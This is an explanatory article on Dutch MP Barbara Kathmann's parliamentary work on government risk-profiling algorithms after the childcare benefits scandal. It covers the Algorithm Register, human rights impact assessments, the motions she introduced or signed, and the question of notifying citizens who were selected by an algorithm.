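# Barbara Kathmann on government algorithms and discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

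## The childcare benefits scandal and Kathmann's place in the response

Barbara Kathmann has been a member of the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) since 31 March 2021. Part of her work concerns the state's use of algorithms, particularly those that help officials choose whom to check for errors or fraud. She has asked the government to make such algorithms visible to the public and to tell citizens when a risk profile selected them. She and fellow member Jesse Six Dijkstra also wrote a bill that would make testing for discrimination compulsory. The background to this work is the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters.

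The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Around 2020 some 583,000 households received this benefit; the poorest could get back up to 96 percent of their costs, the richest a third. The state pays in advance, before anyone can check the claim. The benefits office (Toeslagen), at the time a branch of the tax authority, later worked out what each family was entitled to and reclaimed any excess. This made the scheme easy to abuse, and it meant honest parents who made a mistake could suddenly owe a great deal. From 2011 politicians pushed the office to fight fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept the money. In 2013 the office started using a risk-profiling algorithm, the "risk classification model".

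### How the risk model chose applications

The fullest account of the model comes from the Dutch privacy regulator, the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), which began investigating after a tip in April 2017. In July 2017 the tax authority wrote to the AP that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not single them out for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete.

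The process that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) ran as follows. Each month the office's computer system turned draft awards into formal decisions. Before it did so, the model gave every application a risk score. Staff had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The comparison covered several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre. Each indicator had its own value on a scorecard, and the total came out between 0 and 1. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check. (The office itself put the cut-off a little differently: in principle everything above 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below it.)

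The employee who opened the file could not see which indicators had flagged it. This removed a safeguard, because the employee could not notice if the reason for suspicion was a bad one.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though never by enough on its own to trigger a check. The AP could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority stated that it had been in use since 2013. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The office dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not for legal reasons.

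Officials also used nationality outside the model. When they suspected organised fraud, for instance by the owner of a childcare agency, they looked up the nationalities of the parents involved, because they took a shared nationality as a possible sign of an organised group. In January 2014 the benefits office searched its records for everyone of Ghanaian nationality with a recent claim, and found 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. It did so after tax inspectors found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, all sent from one internet address that they linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The AP never found out why a signal about at most 150 people had led to a search of all Ghanaians. The office's own analysis showed no clear link between nationality and abuse. In February 2014 two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case prompted a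 similar search of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. Management stopped requesting nationality in such searches in June 2019.

### What a selection meant for a family

When an application got a high score, the office held back the payment and usually asked for proof. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, describes what could happen next. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which document was missing, often got no answer. An official could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. The debts easily ran to tens of thousands of euros. Poorer parents often owed the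 most because the state had covered more of their costs.

Under another rule, if a parent with the fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the office assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. These parents could not repay in instalments. Neither threshold was high. A family with several children in day care for 32 hours a week would reach €10,000. The office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. It also had a reason to keep collecting, because the tax authority had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. Families lost their homes, and marriages broke up under the strain. Nobody knows the exact number of victims, but by mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received compensation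 of €30,000 or more.

The algorithm played a smaller part than the scandal's reputation suggests. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small part of the affair compared with harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law. If staff checked 100 applications a month, the model accounted for about 1,200 a year, too few to explain tens of thousands of victims. The €3,000 rule would have ruined parents even if officials had selected them at random. A test for discrimination, of the kind Kathmann later proposed, could have caught the nationality indicator but would not have changed the repayment rules.

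### What the AP and Amnesty International concluded

The AP found that the benefits office had broken privacy law in three ways. It had kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need. In January 2020 its system still held them for 110,000 citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. The office had also used nationality unnecessarily in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud, and the AP judged both uses discriminatory.

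The reasoning on the model depends on objective justification, the legal test of whether a distinction serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. Under European human rights case law, a state needs "very weighty reasons" to treat people differently by nationality, and the office had the burden of proof. Its aim was to find incorrect applications. But a foreigner's right to childcare benefit depends on lawful residence, which for an EU citizen means registration with a Dutch municipality, and the indicator covered neither. It failed the test because an indicator that combined nationality with residence status would have been a better guide to entitlement and made the office's treatment of people depend less on their passport. The state secretary for finance endorsed the findings, and on 25 November 2021 the AP decided to impose a fine, according to the Ministerie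 van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

The two investigations reached different conclusions about race. The AP could not establish that the office had meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or that it could have foreseen such an effect, and it held racial discrimination insufficiently proven. Amnesty International concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. It argued that nationality is part of ethnicity and that the tax authority assumed a link between origin and fraud; officials had called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The government objected that considering whether somebody is Dutch does not make nationality a risk factor. That objection is weak, because a score that depends partly on Dutch citizenship depends partly on nationality. Racial discrimination is harder to infer from the model alone, because it treated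 a Belgian and a Ghanaian alike and counted a Dutch-Moroccan parent as Dutch. The search of all Ghanaian applicants is stronger evidence of racial discrimination.

Amnesty International also asked for a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or their proxies in risk scoring for law enforcement. A proxy is a seemingly neutral trait, such as postcode, that is closely linked to a protected one. Amnesty's other recommendations included a public register of algorithms, meaningful information for the people affected and a compulsory human rights assessment, roughly the issues Kathmann later worked on.

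### The House's motions of 2021

A parliamentary committee had already reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet had resigned in January 2021. On 19 January the House debated the report, and members proposed two motions that still shape Dutch policy on risk profiling.

A motion is a request from the House to the government. It carries political weight because ministers depend on the House's confidence and must explain themselves if they do not comply. But a motion is not law, so it cannot give a municipality or a benefits agency a new legal duty, and citizens cannot enforce it in court.

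In the first motion, *Motie van het lid Marijnissen c.s.*, Marijnissen, Ploumen and colleagues (2021) asked the government to inform the people on the tax authority's blacklist. They also asked for a proposal before 1 March for removing "contaminated data", risk models and the use of nationality from all public bodies. In *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s.*, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) pointed out that deleting nationality does not end the danger, since a profile can also rest on birthplace, postcode or an IP address. They asked the government to exclude nationality, ethnicity and birthplace from every risk model, including the self-learning ones, but did not ask it to exclude postcode. They also requested a register of the algorithms that the state uses, with their purpose and data, so that everyone could monitor them.

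The House adopted both motions, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de rapporteurs* (2023) confirms. Klaver and Ploumen introduced a third in late April, during an all-night debate on cabinet minutes about the scandal. It called for an end to discriminatory algorithms as soon as possible, and only the right-wing parties PVV, FvD and JA21 voted against it, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable.

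| Date | Motion | Names on it | Kathmann in the House? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | Marijnissen and colleagues, no. 21 | Marijnissen, Ploumen, Dijkhoff, Klaver, Ouwehand, Van Kooten-Arissen, Azarkan, Van Brenk, Krol | No |
| 19 January 2021 | Klaver and colleagues, no. 16 | Klaver, Azarkan, Jetten, Van Kooten-Arissen, Marijnissen, Ploumen, Ouwehand, Van Brenk | No |
| Late April 2021 | Klaver and Ploumen, on ending discriminatory algorithms | Klaver, Ploumen | Yes, since 31 March |

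The January motions left the government room to decide how to carry them out. Three days before the deadline of 1 March, the state secretary for the interior, Knops (2021), wrote that he could not meet it because he had to consult other ministries. In April the government explained how it would interpret the two requests. Instead of the outright exclusion the House had asked for, it would check whether each use of data on people's origin was lawful, and it would not abolish risk models in advance. It also widened the review beyond the three variables in Klaver's motion to anything that points to origin.

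### The register, the IAMA and the algorithm directorate

The Algorithm Register is the public website on which Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The next state secretary for the interior presented it as a response to the Klaver motion and to a later motion that sought to make registration compulsory, in her reply to Amnesty, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). She added that a compulsory register would need a law. Entries fall into three categories. Category A covers high-risk AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. Category B covers high-impact algorithms, which affect citizens directly but are not high-risk AI systems. These can include a simple points list for choosing whom to check. Category C covers the rest.

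The interior ministry published the human rights impact assessment (IAMA) in 2021. Officials use this questionnaire to weigh an algorithm's effects on fundamental rights before they put the algorithm into service.

Since 2023, a directorate of the AP has coordinated the supervision of algorithms across Dutch regulators. In July of that year, the directorate reported a lack of mature and binding instruments for controlling risky algorithms. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) was harsher in November. It argued that the register and the IAMA depended on the goodwill of public bodies, that the new supervisor had too few powers and too little money, and that the government had still not ruled out origin as a criterion in risk models.

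### Kathmann's route to the subject

Kathmann was not involved in the January motions. She was an alderwoman in Rotterdam until mid-February 2021 and entered the House for the Labour Party (PvdA) ten weeks after the debate. Klaver, the leader of GroenLinks, and Ploumen, the leader of Kathmann's party, introduced the April motion. Ploumen's name is on all three motions.

Kathmann's first portfolio covered security, justice and the interior, and she later spoke for her party on social affairs, employment, economic affairs and climate. She took on digital affairs and privacy only after the election of November 2023, when she won a seat on the joint list of GroenLinks and Labour. Amnesty published its assessment of the voluntary instruments around the same time.

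GroenLinks-PvdA put Kathmann 32nd on its list for the 2025 election and won only 20 seats. But Dutch voters choose a person on a list, and a candidate with enough personal votes can pass colleagues placed higher. Kathmann received 29,633 votes, almost three times her 2023 total, and kept her seat in the House. Since 2026 she has sat there for PRO (Progressief Nederland), the party's successor.

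## Making government algorithms visible: the register, impact assessments and expert inspection

Kathmann debated government algorithms well before digital affairs became her portfolio. On 22 March 2022, nine months before the government launched the Algorithm Register, she spoke in committee for Labour and the small party Volt. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), she warned against a register that would be of no use to citizens and companies, and cited Amsterdam's register as a good example. She said people had to be able to understand the information. She also called for attention to the data behind an algorithm and the way officials apply it.

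She also argued that public bodies should not make far-reaching decisions with algorithms that keep learning while in use, and should not use any algorithm whose workings are unclear. She based this on administrative law, which requires public bodies to give proper reasons for their decisions. That argument works better for decisions than for risk selection, because a benefits agency can have sound reasons for stopping a payment after a manual check and still be unable to explain why it checked that person.

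The register went online in December 2022. When the committee met again on 15 February 2023, the register held 109 algorithms, and Kathmann called the number public bodies had submitted dismal. She still welcomed the register and the new algorithm directorate at the AP, and credited both to motions by Klaver and by Van Baarle of the party DENK. But she did not think registers, regulators and human rights tests could settle the ethical questions. "A fool with a tool is still a fool," she told the committee, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023).

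She also asked whether the register met the accessibility rules for government websites, whether anybody would check the entries for plain language, and whether citizens could help test it. Van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, had just said that the register was mainly for researchers and interest groups, and that people without training could not make good use of it on their own. In September 2025 the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations said the register was primarily meant to provide transparency to citizens. A researcher needs the variables and test results, while a parent whose payment has been blocked needs to know what the algorithm had to do with it.

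### The motions of 28 March 2023

The House followed up the committee meeting with a short plenary debate, in which each member has two minutes to speak and can introduce motions. The state secretary then advises against each motion or leaves it to the House's judgement. Kathmann said that she shared her colleagues' impatience and would sign every motion that pressed for faster action. She argued that a discriminatory algorithm means a discriminatory government, whether the government knows it or not. She introduced one motion and co-signed four that Van Baarle introduced. Two motions by Leijten, of the Socialist Party, dealt with closely related subjects. The full debate is in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*.

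| No. | Request | Signatories | State secretary's advice | Vote, 4 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 988 | Equip the AP to supervise the working, use and content of algorithms | Leijten | Against | Rejected |
| 989 | Define high-risk algorithms, list all those in government and put them in the register | Van Baarle, Kathmann | Against | Rejected |
| 990 | Draw up model contracts with safeguards against discrimination for outsourced algorithms | Van Baarle, Kathmann | Against | Rejected |
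| 991 | Put compulsory safeguards against discrimination in the AI Act implementation framework, for public and private bodies | Van Baarle, Kathmann | Against | Rejected |
| 992 | Oblige public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms before the end of 2023 | Van Baarle, Kathmann | Against | Rejected |
| 995 | Study whether expert teams with full, confidential access can help to combat discriminatory algorithms | Kathmann, Van Baarle, Bouchallikh | Left to the House | Adopted |
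| 1001 (first 987) | End the blanket exemption of law enforcement algorithms from the register | Leijten | Against the first version | Adopted |

Labour voted for all seven motions. The party-by-party results in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023) show that the outcome depended on the four coalition parties, VVD, D66, CDA and ChristenUnie. All four supported Kathmann's own motion and opposed those she had signed with Van Baarle, except that D66 voted for the one on safeguards in the implementation framework. The right-wing parties JA21 and FVD wanted a definition and compulsory registration, but they voted against the three motions whose requests mentioned discrimination.

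The only proposal of Kathmann's that passed asked for a study, which committed the government to less than any of her four rejected motions would have. Those asked for a definition, contracts, binding safeguards and a legal duty.

### Expert teams

Kathmann had taken the idea of expert teams from Joris Krijger, a doctoral researcher at Erasmus University. He argued that a register was not enough and that specialists should be able to take an algorithm apart, under a duty of secrecy if necessary, to see how its makers had developed it and how officials applied it. In February she had suggested building on an existing committee at the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. In *Motie van het lid Kathmann c.s*, Kathmann, Van Baarle and Bouchallikh (2023) justified their request on the grounds that a register gives no full view of the algorithm itself.

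The childcare benefits scandal supports the case for expert inspection. Public bodies describe their own algorithms in the register, and in 2017 the tax authority gave the AP a false account of the nationality data it held. It could have made the same mistake in a register entry. An expert with access to the model's scorecard would have found the nationality indicator on it.

In February, Van Huffelen was lukewarm and did not want to add another committee. Kathmann replied that the main issue was the algorithms that had to stay secret, because the public could not inspect them itself. Van Huffelen answered that regulators always have access, even to police algorithms. By March, she thought it "a very good idea" to see whether expert teams were possible.

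Her point about the regulators had some merit. The AP can investigate and impose fines wherever an algorithm processes personal data, and an algorithm that picks out people for a check almost always does. Expert teams would therefore add little legal access for risk profiling, but they could add capacity. Leijten told the committee that the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and policy, inspected six algorithms a year and that this was a huge job. At that rate, inspecting the 86 algorithms that ministries had reported to it would take about fourteen years.

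The motion left open who would appoint the experts and whether a public body would have to act on their findings. The second question matters more, because a confidential report is easy to ignore. In April 2024 Six Dijkstra, then a member for the party NSC, discussed the fraud algorithms at the tax authority, the UWV, the municipality of Rotterdam and the student finance agency DUO. He said that people had often noticed the problem in time, but that the officials responsible had ignored their warnings.

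Leijten's adopted motion offered another way to check secret algorithms. A public body could keep a law enforcement algorithm out of the register only if publication would harm an investigation, and it would have to give reasons and let the regulator inspect the algorithm. This required no new teams, but the regulator would need enough staff.

In September 2025, the state secretary for the interior, Van Marum, set out his plans for the register. He assigned the inspection work to IT auditors and the AP, and did not mention expert teams.

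### Waiting for the AI Act

In *Motie van de leden Van Baarle en Kathmann*, Van Baarle and Kathmann (2023) justified compulsory registration on the grounds that the ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the Court of Audit but only 28 were in the register. Rahimi, of the liberal VVD, objected that he counted 109. Both may have been right, because the register also covers municipalities and other public bodies, and in February Bouchallikh had put the central government's own entries at fewer than 30. If so, the ministries had registered about a third of the algorithms they had reported.

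Van Huffelen opposed the motion because she still had to decide what an entry should contain and preferred to start with voluntary registration. She also thought it more useful to follow the European rules than to pass a Dutch law first. In a July 2023 letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, she agreed that registration should become compulsory, but explained that the AI Act would set up a European database with its own registration duties and that its text was not final. She wrote that a Dutch bill would not take effect any sooner and might not fit the European rules, in which case public bodies would have to adjust to one set of duties after another.

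That last concern was reasonable. The rest of Van Huffelen's case was weaker, partly because of what she wrote in the same letter. The AI Act leaves countries little room to impose extra registration duties on suppliers of AI systems, but it does allow them for the bodies that use such systems. The Netherlands could make its own rules for simpler algorithms outside the Act's scope. Van Huffelen even thought some of these algorithms needed rules, because simple systems had led to discrimination before. She could have started a bill for them without knowing the final European text.

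In February 2023 she had said that central government should fill the register by the end of that year, but in July she promised that it would be up to date in 2025, with at least the high-risk algorithms in it. The register had grown from 109 entries to 123 in half a year, which she admitted was not good enough.

### What counts as high risk

In the February debate, Van Baarle asked three times what a high-risk algorithm was and how many the government had. Van Huffelen described them as algorithms that involve personal data or have a large impact on people's lives, and referred him to the draft AI Act for the details. She did not yet have a complete count. In March she rejected a separate Dutch definition, arguing that a single European standard made more sense because many algorithms come from abroad. Van Baarle doubted that the European definition, a list of sectors, would be broad enough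 to deal with discrimination.

An inventory by the ministries in 2025 suggests that he was right to worry. Of the 357 algorithms they counted, 13 were in category A (high-risk AI systems under the AI Act), 247 in category B (high-impact algorithms) and 97 in category C. If the House had made registration compulsory for high-risk algorithms and the government had applied the European definition, less than 4 percent of the ministries' algorithms would have had to be registered. Van Baarle and Kathmann's motion on registration would therefore have had little effect without their motion on the definition. Algorithms in category B do not necessarily discriminate, but the category can include simple risk-selection lists.

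Van Huffelen referred to other documents in response to the two other motions. She considered model contracts unnecessary because discrimination was already illegal and the government's implementation framework would cover the matter. She then advised against compulsory safeguards in that framework, partly because the AI Act would already forbid discrimination. Van Baarle said he was fed up with being sent from one text to the next.

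Van Huffelen sent the first version of the framework to the House in July, and it proved him right. It combined existing legal norms with recommendations. She stressed that it was not a checklist, and public bodies would still have to weigh many of the measures themselves. Kathmann and Van Baarle had asked for something binding on suppliers and municipalities.

### The compulsory human rights test

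The House did adopt a motion by D66 MP Dekker-Abdulaziz to require both registration and an IAMA for all new high-risk algorithms in central government. Computable reported a large majority but did not break down the vote by party. D66 voted against the broader registration motion by Van Baarle and Kathmann, which also covered existing algorithms and applied to all public bodies.

Kathmann had supported a human rights test since at least March 2022, when she backed questions about it from D66 and GroenLinks and asked why the government was not preparing a comprehensive law. She doubted that the AI Act would protect people well enough. In February 2023 she said that the draft AI Act excluded law enforcement and border management from the test, and asked Rahimi whether the VVD agreed that the test should apply everywhere. Rahimi said that he had no answer.

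In the same debate, Bouchallikh said that the House had already asked for a compulsory assessment, but that according to the register none had been done. Van Huffelen answered that the tax authority, the agency that collects fines and several municipalities and provinces had done such assessments, and that the register was incomplete. If so, a citizen who looked up an algorithm could not tell whether it had never been assessed or its assessment was missing from the register.

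In July 2023 the IAMA was still only a recommended measure in the government's framework. Van Huffelen promised to carry out the Dekker-Abdulaziz motion, using the latest text of the AI Act to decide what was high risk. This left out algorithms already in use and new high-impact algorithms that the AI Act did not class as high-risk. An IAMA is also limited because the organisation that wants to use the algorithm fills in the answers itself.

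### A regulator with teeth

Kathmann's other recurring subject was the AP. In 2022 she pointed out that it had said it needed €100 million to investigate, enforce and fine properly, and that the cabinet was offering €8 million extra. A year later she took up the Christian Democrat Slootweg's description of the new algorithm directorate as more of an expertise centre than a regulator, and asked what the AP could do if other regulators refused to work with it.

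Van Huffelen denied that the AP lacked power and cited the fine it had given the tax authority. But she conceded that there was no legal basis yet for supervising algorithms that don't process personal data. Leijten's motion on equipping the AP addressed this. Van Huffelen advised against it because the government was already giving the AP money and a coordinating role. Labour voted for the motion and all four coalition parties voted against it. Since most risk profiling involves personal data, a lack of money was probably a greater obstacle than the missing legal basis in the cases that concerned Kathmann.

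Kathmann returned to the subject on 17 April 2024, by then as a member for GroenLinks-PvdA. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024), she asked the government to set out in writing which regulator does what, because she did not want to leave that to the regulators. The Christian Democrat Krul had just counted seven regulators that the cabinet consulted on digital matters. Kathmann also asked for a national plan for algorithms and AI, and for an explanation in the letters that people receive after a risk selection.

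Six Dijkstra disagreed with Kathmann in that debate. He feared that each new scandal would add another layer of frameworks until nobody had an overview of them, and he preferred a few firm principles and a strong AP. Kathmann also wanted a strong AP, and the bill they later wrote together covers both registration and enforcement by the AP.

### A thousand entries and still no legal duty

The register grew from 340 algorithms in April 2024, most of them from municipalities, to 675 on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by September of that year. The House kept pressing the government. Six Dijkstra introduced a motion asking ministries for a schedule for their high-impact algorithms, and in January 2025 members asked the government to look again at a legal duty.

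Van Marum answered on 9 September 2025 that he did not consider a legal duty appropriate "at this moment". Public bodies were becoming more aware of the risks, he wrote, and the ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems before the end of the year. He wanted to turn the government's framework into standards that an independent auditor could check. A municipality's executive would then account for the audit to its council, and this would help the AP supervise. He also asked the central government's audit service to test the register's quality and completeness.

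The AI Act was in force by then, so Van Huffelen's main reason for waiting no longer applied. Van Marum relied on voluntary progress, and the figures partly support him, since the register had grown eightfold in just over two years without a law. But it is hard to judge how complete a register of a thousand entries is without knowing how many algorithms there are. The ministries had made their own inventory, which is a start, but it doesn't cover most public bodies.

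The audits have a similar weakness. An auditor can report that a municipality has left an algorithm out of the register, and the council can complain about it, but without a duty to register, the AP cannot penalise the municipality. Van Marum himself wrote that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. In 2023 Leijten opposed using the audit service for a review of discriminatory algorithms because it advises on government systems that it later has to audit. Van Huffelen saw no conflict between the two roles.

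A legal duty would have drawbacks too. In the April 2024 debate, Van der Werf of D66 asked whether small municipalities had the staff for it. Valize, of the radical-right PVV, thought that writing up an algorithm took little work and supported compulsory registration, although his party had voted against it a year earlier. His estimate is plausible for a short description, but less so for an entry backed by a human rights assessment. Requiring municipalities to submit entries is also easier than ensuring that the entries are useful. In 2023, Slootweg found that many lacked a clear explanation of how the algorithm was applied.

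### Outside government and earlier in the process

In the April 2024 debate, Kathmann also argued that the House should regulate algorithms as strictly in sectors where people depend on private organisations as in government, and mentioned health insurers, education and the debt industry. The following month, in *Motie van het lid Kathmann* (Kathmann, 2024), she asked the government to map the algorithms and AI that such organisations use, set clear rules for transparent and ethical use, and arrange suitable supervision for each sector. The House rejected the motion. Kathmann was asking for a lot at once, when the government did not have a complete list of its own algorithms.

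In June 2025 she and Six Dijkstra wrote a checklist to help members of the House recognise when a bill will require digital implementation. Members who notice this during the debate can ask, before anyone has built the system, which data an agency will use and whom it will select.

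## Telling citizens that a risk profile selected them

Someone who has lost a benefit cannot find out from the Algorithm Register whether an algorithm selected their file. Kathmann wanted public bodies to put that information in the letter to the citizen. She raised the idea in committee on 17 April 2024, and five days later she and Six Dijkstra turned it into a motion.

### Two versions of one motion

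The General Administrative Law Act (*Algemene wet bestuursrecht*) contains the basic rules for how Dutch public bodies treat citizens. It requires a public body that makes a decision about someone to tell that person how to object. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2024) pointed out in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* that this duty does not cover the selection before the decision. They asked the government to study a wider duty and wanted judges to review the selection even when the citizen had not complained about it.

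They postponed the vote on the motion. It was still pending in January 2025, and on 20 February they replaced it with an amended version.

| | April 2024 (no. 1157) | February 2025 (no. 1287) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the government | Study a duty to inform citizens | Inform citizens |
| Cases covered | Every letter or decision that works against a citizen | Risk selection that led to a decision |
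| Selection criteria | State them in the letter | No request |
| Courts | Ask judges to review the selection on their own initiative | No request |
| Role of the AP | Joint study | Joint design of the notice |
| Deadline | Before the summer recess | Three months |
| Outcome | Held over, then replaced | Adopted unanimously |

The new version asked for action instead of a study, but for less information. Its legal reasoning was also weaker. In 2024 the two members had said that articles 3:45 and 6:23 of the Act did not cover the selection. In *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) argued that the same articles already required openness about algorithms. Their earlier reading was better, because these articles only require public bodies to tell people how they can challenge a decision.

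Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation, left the motion to the House's judgement. Every party voted for it on 4 March 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's record, though the government's later reply gives the date as 6 March. In its programme, the coalition had promised more transparency about algorithms, which made the motion hard to oppose. On the same day, the House rejected a more concrete motion by Ergin, of DENK, for a list of all algorithms whose selections affect people without meaningful human intervention.

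### What Kathmann argued

In the committee debate of 28 January 2025, Kathmann said that automation made the government's work efficient, but that citizens often lost the right to know why the government had made a choice. According to the Tweede Kamer's report, she wanted every letter about a decision that followed a risk selection to name the algorithm and the factors behind it, such as age, postcode or home situation. This went further than her request three weeks later. She did not think a full register of algorithms would be enough, because people would still wonder what each one did. She therefore also promoted a model from civil society groups that awards an algorithm up to five stars for being published, explained, checked, testable and open.

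She thought the letters would help officials too, because whoever writes one, or deals with the complaint that follows, needs to know how the algorithm works. The childcare benefits scandal supports her argument, since the employees who checked the files could not see why the model had flagged them. Kathmann feared that officials still accepted algorithms' results too easily, and she asked how citizens could tell whether a person had been involved. Szabó answered that this was currently hard to say in many cases.

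In the plenary debate of 20 February, Kathmann linked the motion to fraud checks. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, she said that if the government used algorithms for these checks at all, people needed transparency and a clear route to justice.

### Why the usual rules miss the selection

In administrative law, authorities must give reasons for their decisions, such as a fine or the end of a benefit, and citizens can object to those decisions and go to court. Choosing a file for a check does not in itself change anyone's rights, so it usually does not count as a decision.

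Privacy law leaves a similar gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), public bodies must tell people why they process personal data and what kinds of data they use, but they can do so in a privacy statement on a website. They must give people additional information about automated decisions under Article 22, which in principle bans decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly serious effects.

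In 2024 the state secretary for tax affairs asked the AP how Article 22 applied to the selection tools of the tax authority, the benefits office and customs. The AP advised on 10 October that risk selection falls outside the ban if an agency uses it only to decide whether to take a step such as asking for information, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. It attached five conditions, which the interior ministry lists in Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026):

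1. The agency investigates possible discrimination in advance and deals with it.
2. It tests for discrimination again at regular intervals.
3. Legal consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
5. The person can know about the selection if a decision follows.

The fifth condition requires the agency to tell a person the reason for their selection if the selection led it to handle a file in a certain way or to consider taking a decision. The agency must do this at the latest when it announces the decision. The AP allows exceptions, for instance to protect supervision, and a more general explanation can then be enough.

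The AP considers human intervention meaningful if the official knows how the selection works and checks whether the assumption behind it holds in that case. Citizens cannot see whether this has happened. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het bericht dat bestuursorganen risicoprofilering mogen toepassen*, state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) agreed that without clear documentation and transparency it is practically impossible to establish whether a decision rested on profiling alone. The best argument for the motion is that the government relies on human review to keep risk selection lawful, but people who do not know they were selected have no reason to ask about the review.

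The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the AP's advice. She argued that the five conditions are hard to reconcile with Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling, and that the AP overlooked the right to private life. Van Marum and Struycken replied that the conditions are meant for selections outside Article 22. Ergin thought the AP was more lenient than the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in the SCHUFA case that a preparatory step can sometimes count as an automated decision. The state secretaries saw no contradiction, since the court had also stressed meaningful human intervention.

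### An invented case

Els receives a benefit that depends on her income and on who lives with her. She moved twice last year, and her working hours vary.

| Step | What the agency does | What Els learns |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | An algorithm scores all recipients, and her moves and changing income give her a high score | Nothing, unless she reads about risk selection in general on the agency's website |
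| Check | An official asks for her payslips and tenancy agreement | That the agency is checking her, but not why it chose her |
| Human review | The official finds that she lives where she said she did, but reported a pay rise two months late | Nothing about how the official weighed the algorithm's result |
| Decision | The agency reclaims €480 | Nothing yet |
| Letter | The agency sends her the decision | The amount, the reason for reclaiming it and how to object |

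Under the 2025 motion, the agency would state in the letter that a risk selection had led to the check. Under the rule that Kathmann and Six Dijkstra wanted the government to study in 2024, it would also mention the moves and the changing income. Els would still have reported her pay rise late, but if she believes the agency keeps singling out people who move often, she would know what to complain about.

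If the official finds no mistake and leaves the benefit as it is, the agency takes no decision, and the 2025 motion does not require it to tell Els anything. She could go through the same check every year without learning why. This is a serious limitation, because a bad profile leads officials to check many people who have done nothing wrong. The 2024 version would have covered her only if a demand for documents counted as a letter that works against a citizen.

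### The reply of November 2025

The government missed the three-month deadline. In June 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties wrote that it needed more time to consult other departments. Van Marum, who had succeeded Szabó, replied on 14 November, more than eight months after the vote.

He accepted the main request in Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie's *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren als er (deels) geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2025). When a risk selection leads to a check and the check to a decision, the public body must say in the decision that the selection was the reason for the check. Preferably, it should also explain what role the selection played afterwards and link to the register or its own website. The link's usefulness depends on what the page contains, and register entries were still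 incomplete in October 2026, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026).

According to Van Marum's own summary, the AP had gone further and wanted people to be told why they had been selected. Under his approach, the agency would tell Els that a selection had led to the check, but not that her moves had raised her score. He did not rule out personal explanations, but he could not say whether they were feasible. Agencies would have to pass the details from the algorithm to other systems and translate them into simple language, which is especially hard for agencies that use many selection tools or make very large numbers of decisions.

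Van Marum refused to design the notice together with the AP. He wrote that the AP enforces and explains the GDPR, so it cannot help make policy for carrying out the law's requirements. This is a fair reason not to let the AP write rules that it may later have to judge, but a weaker reason for leaving it out altogether. Van Marum acknowledged that he could ask the AP to interpret the law, but saw no need because its advice was recent.

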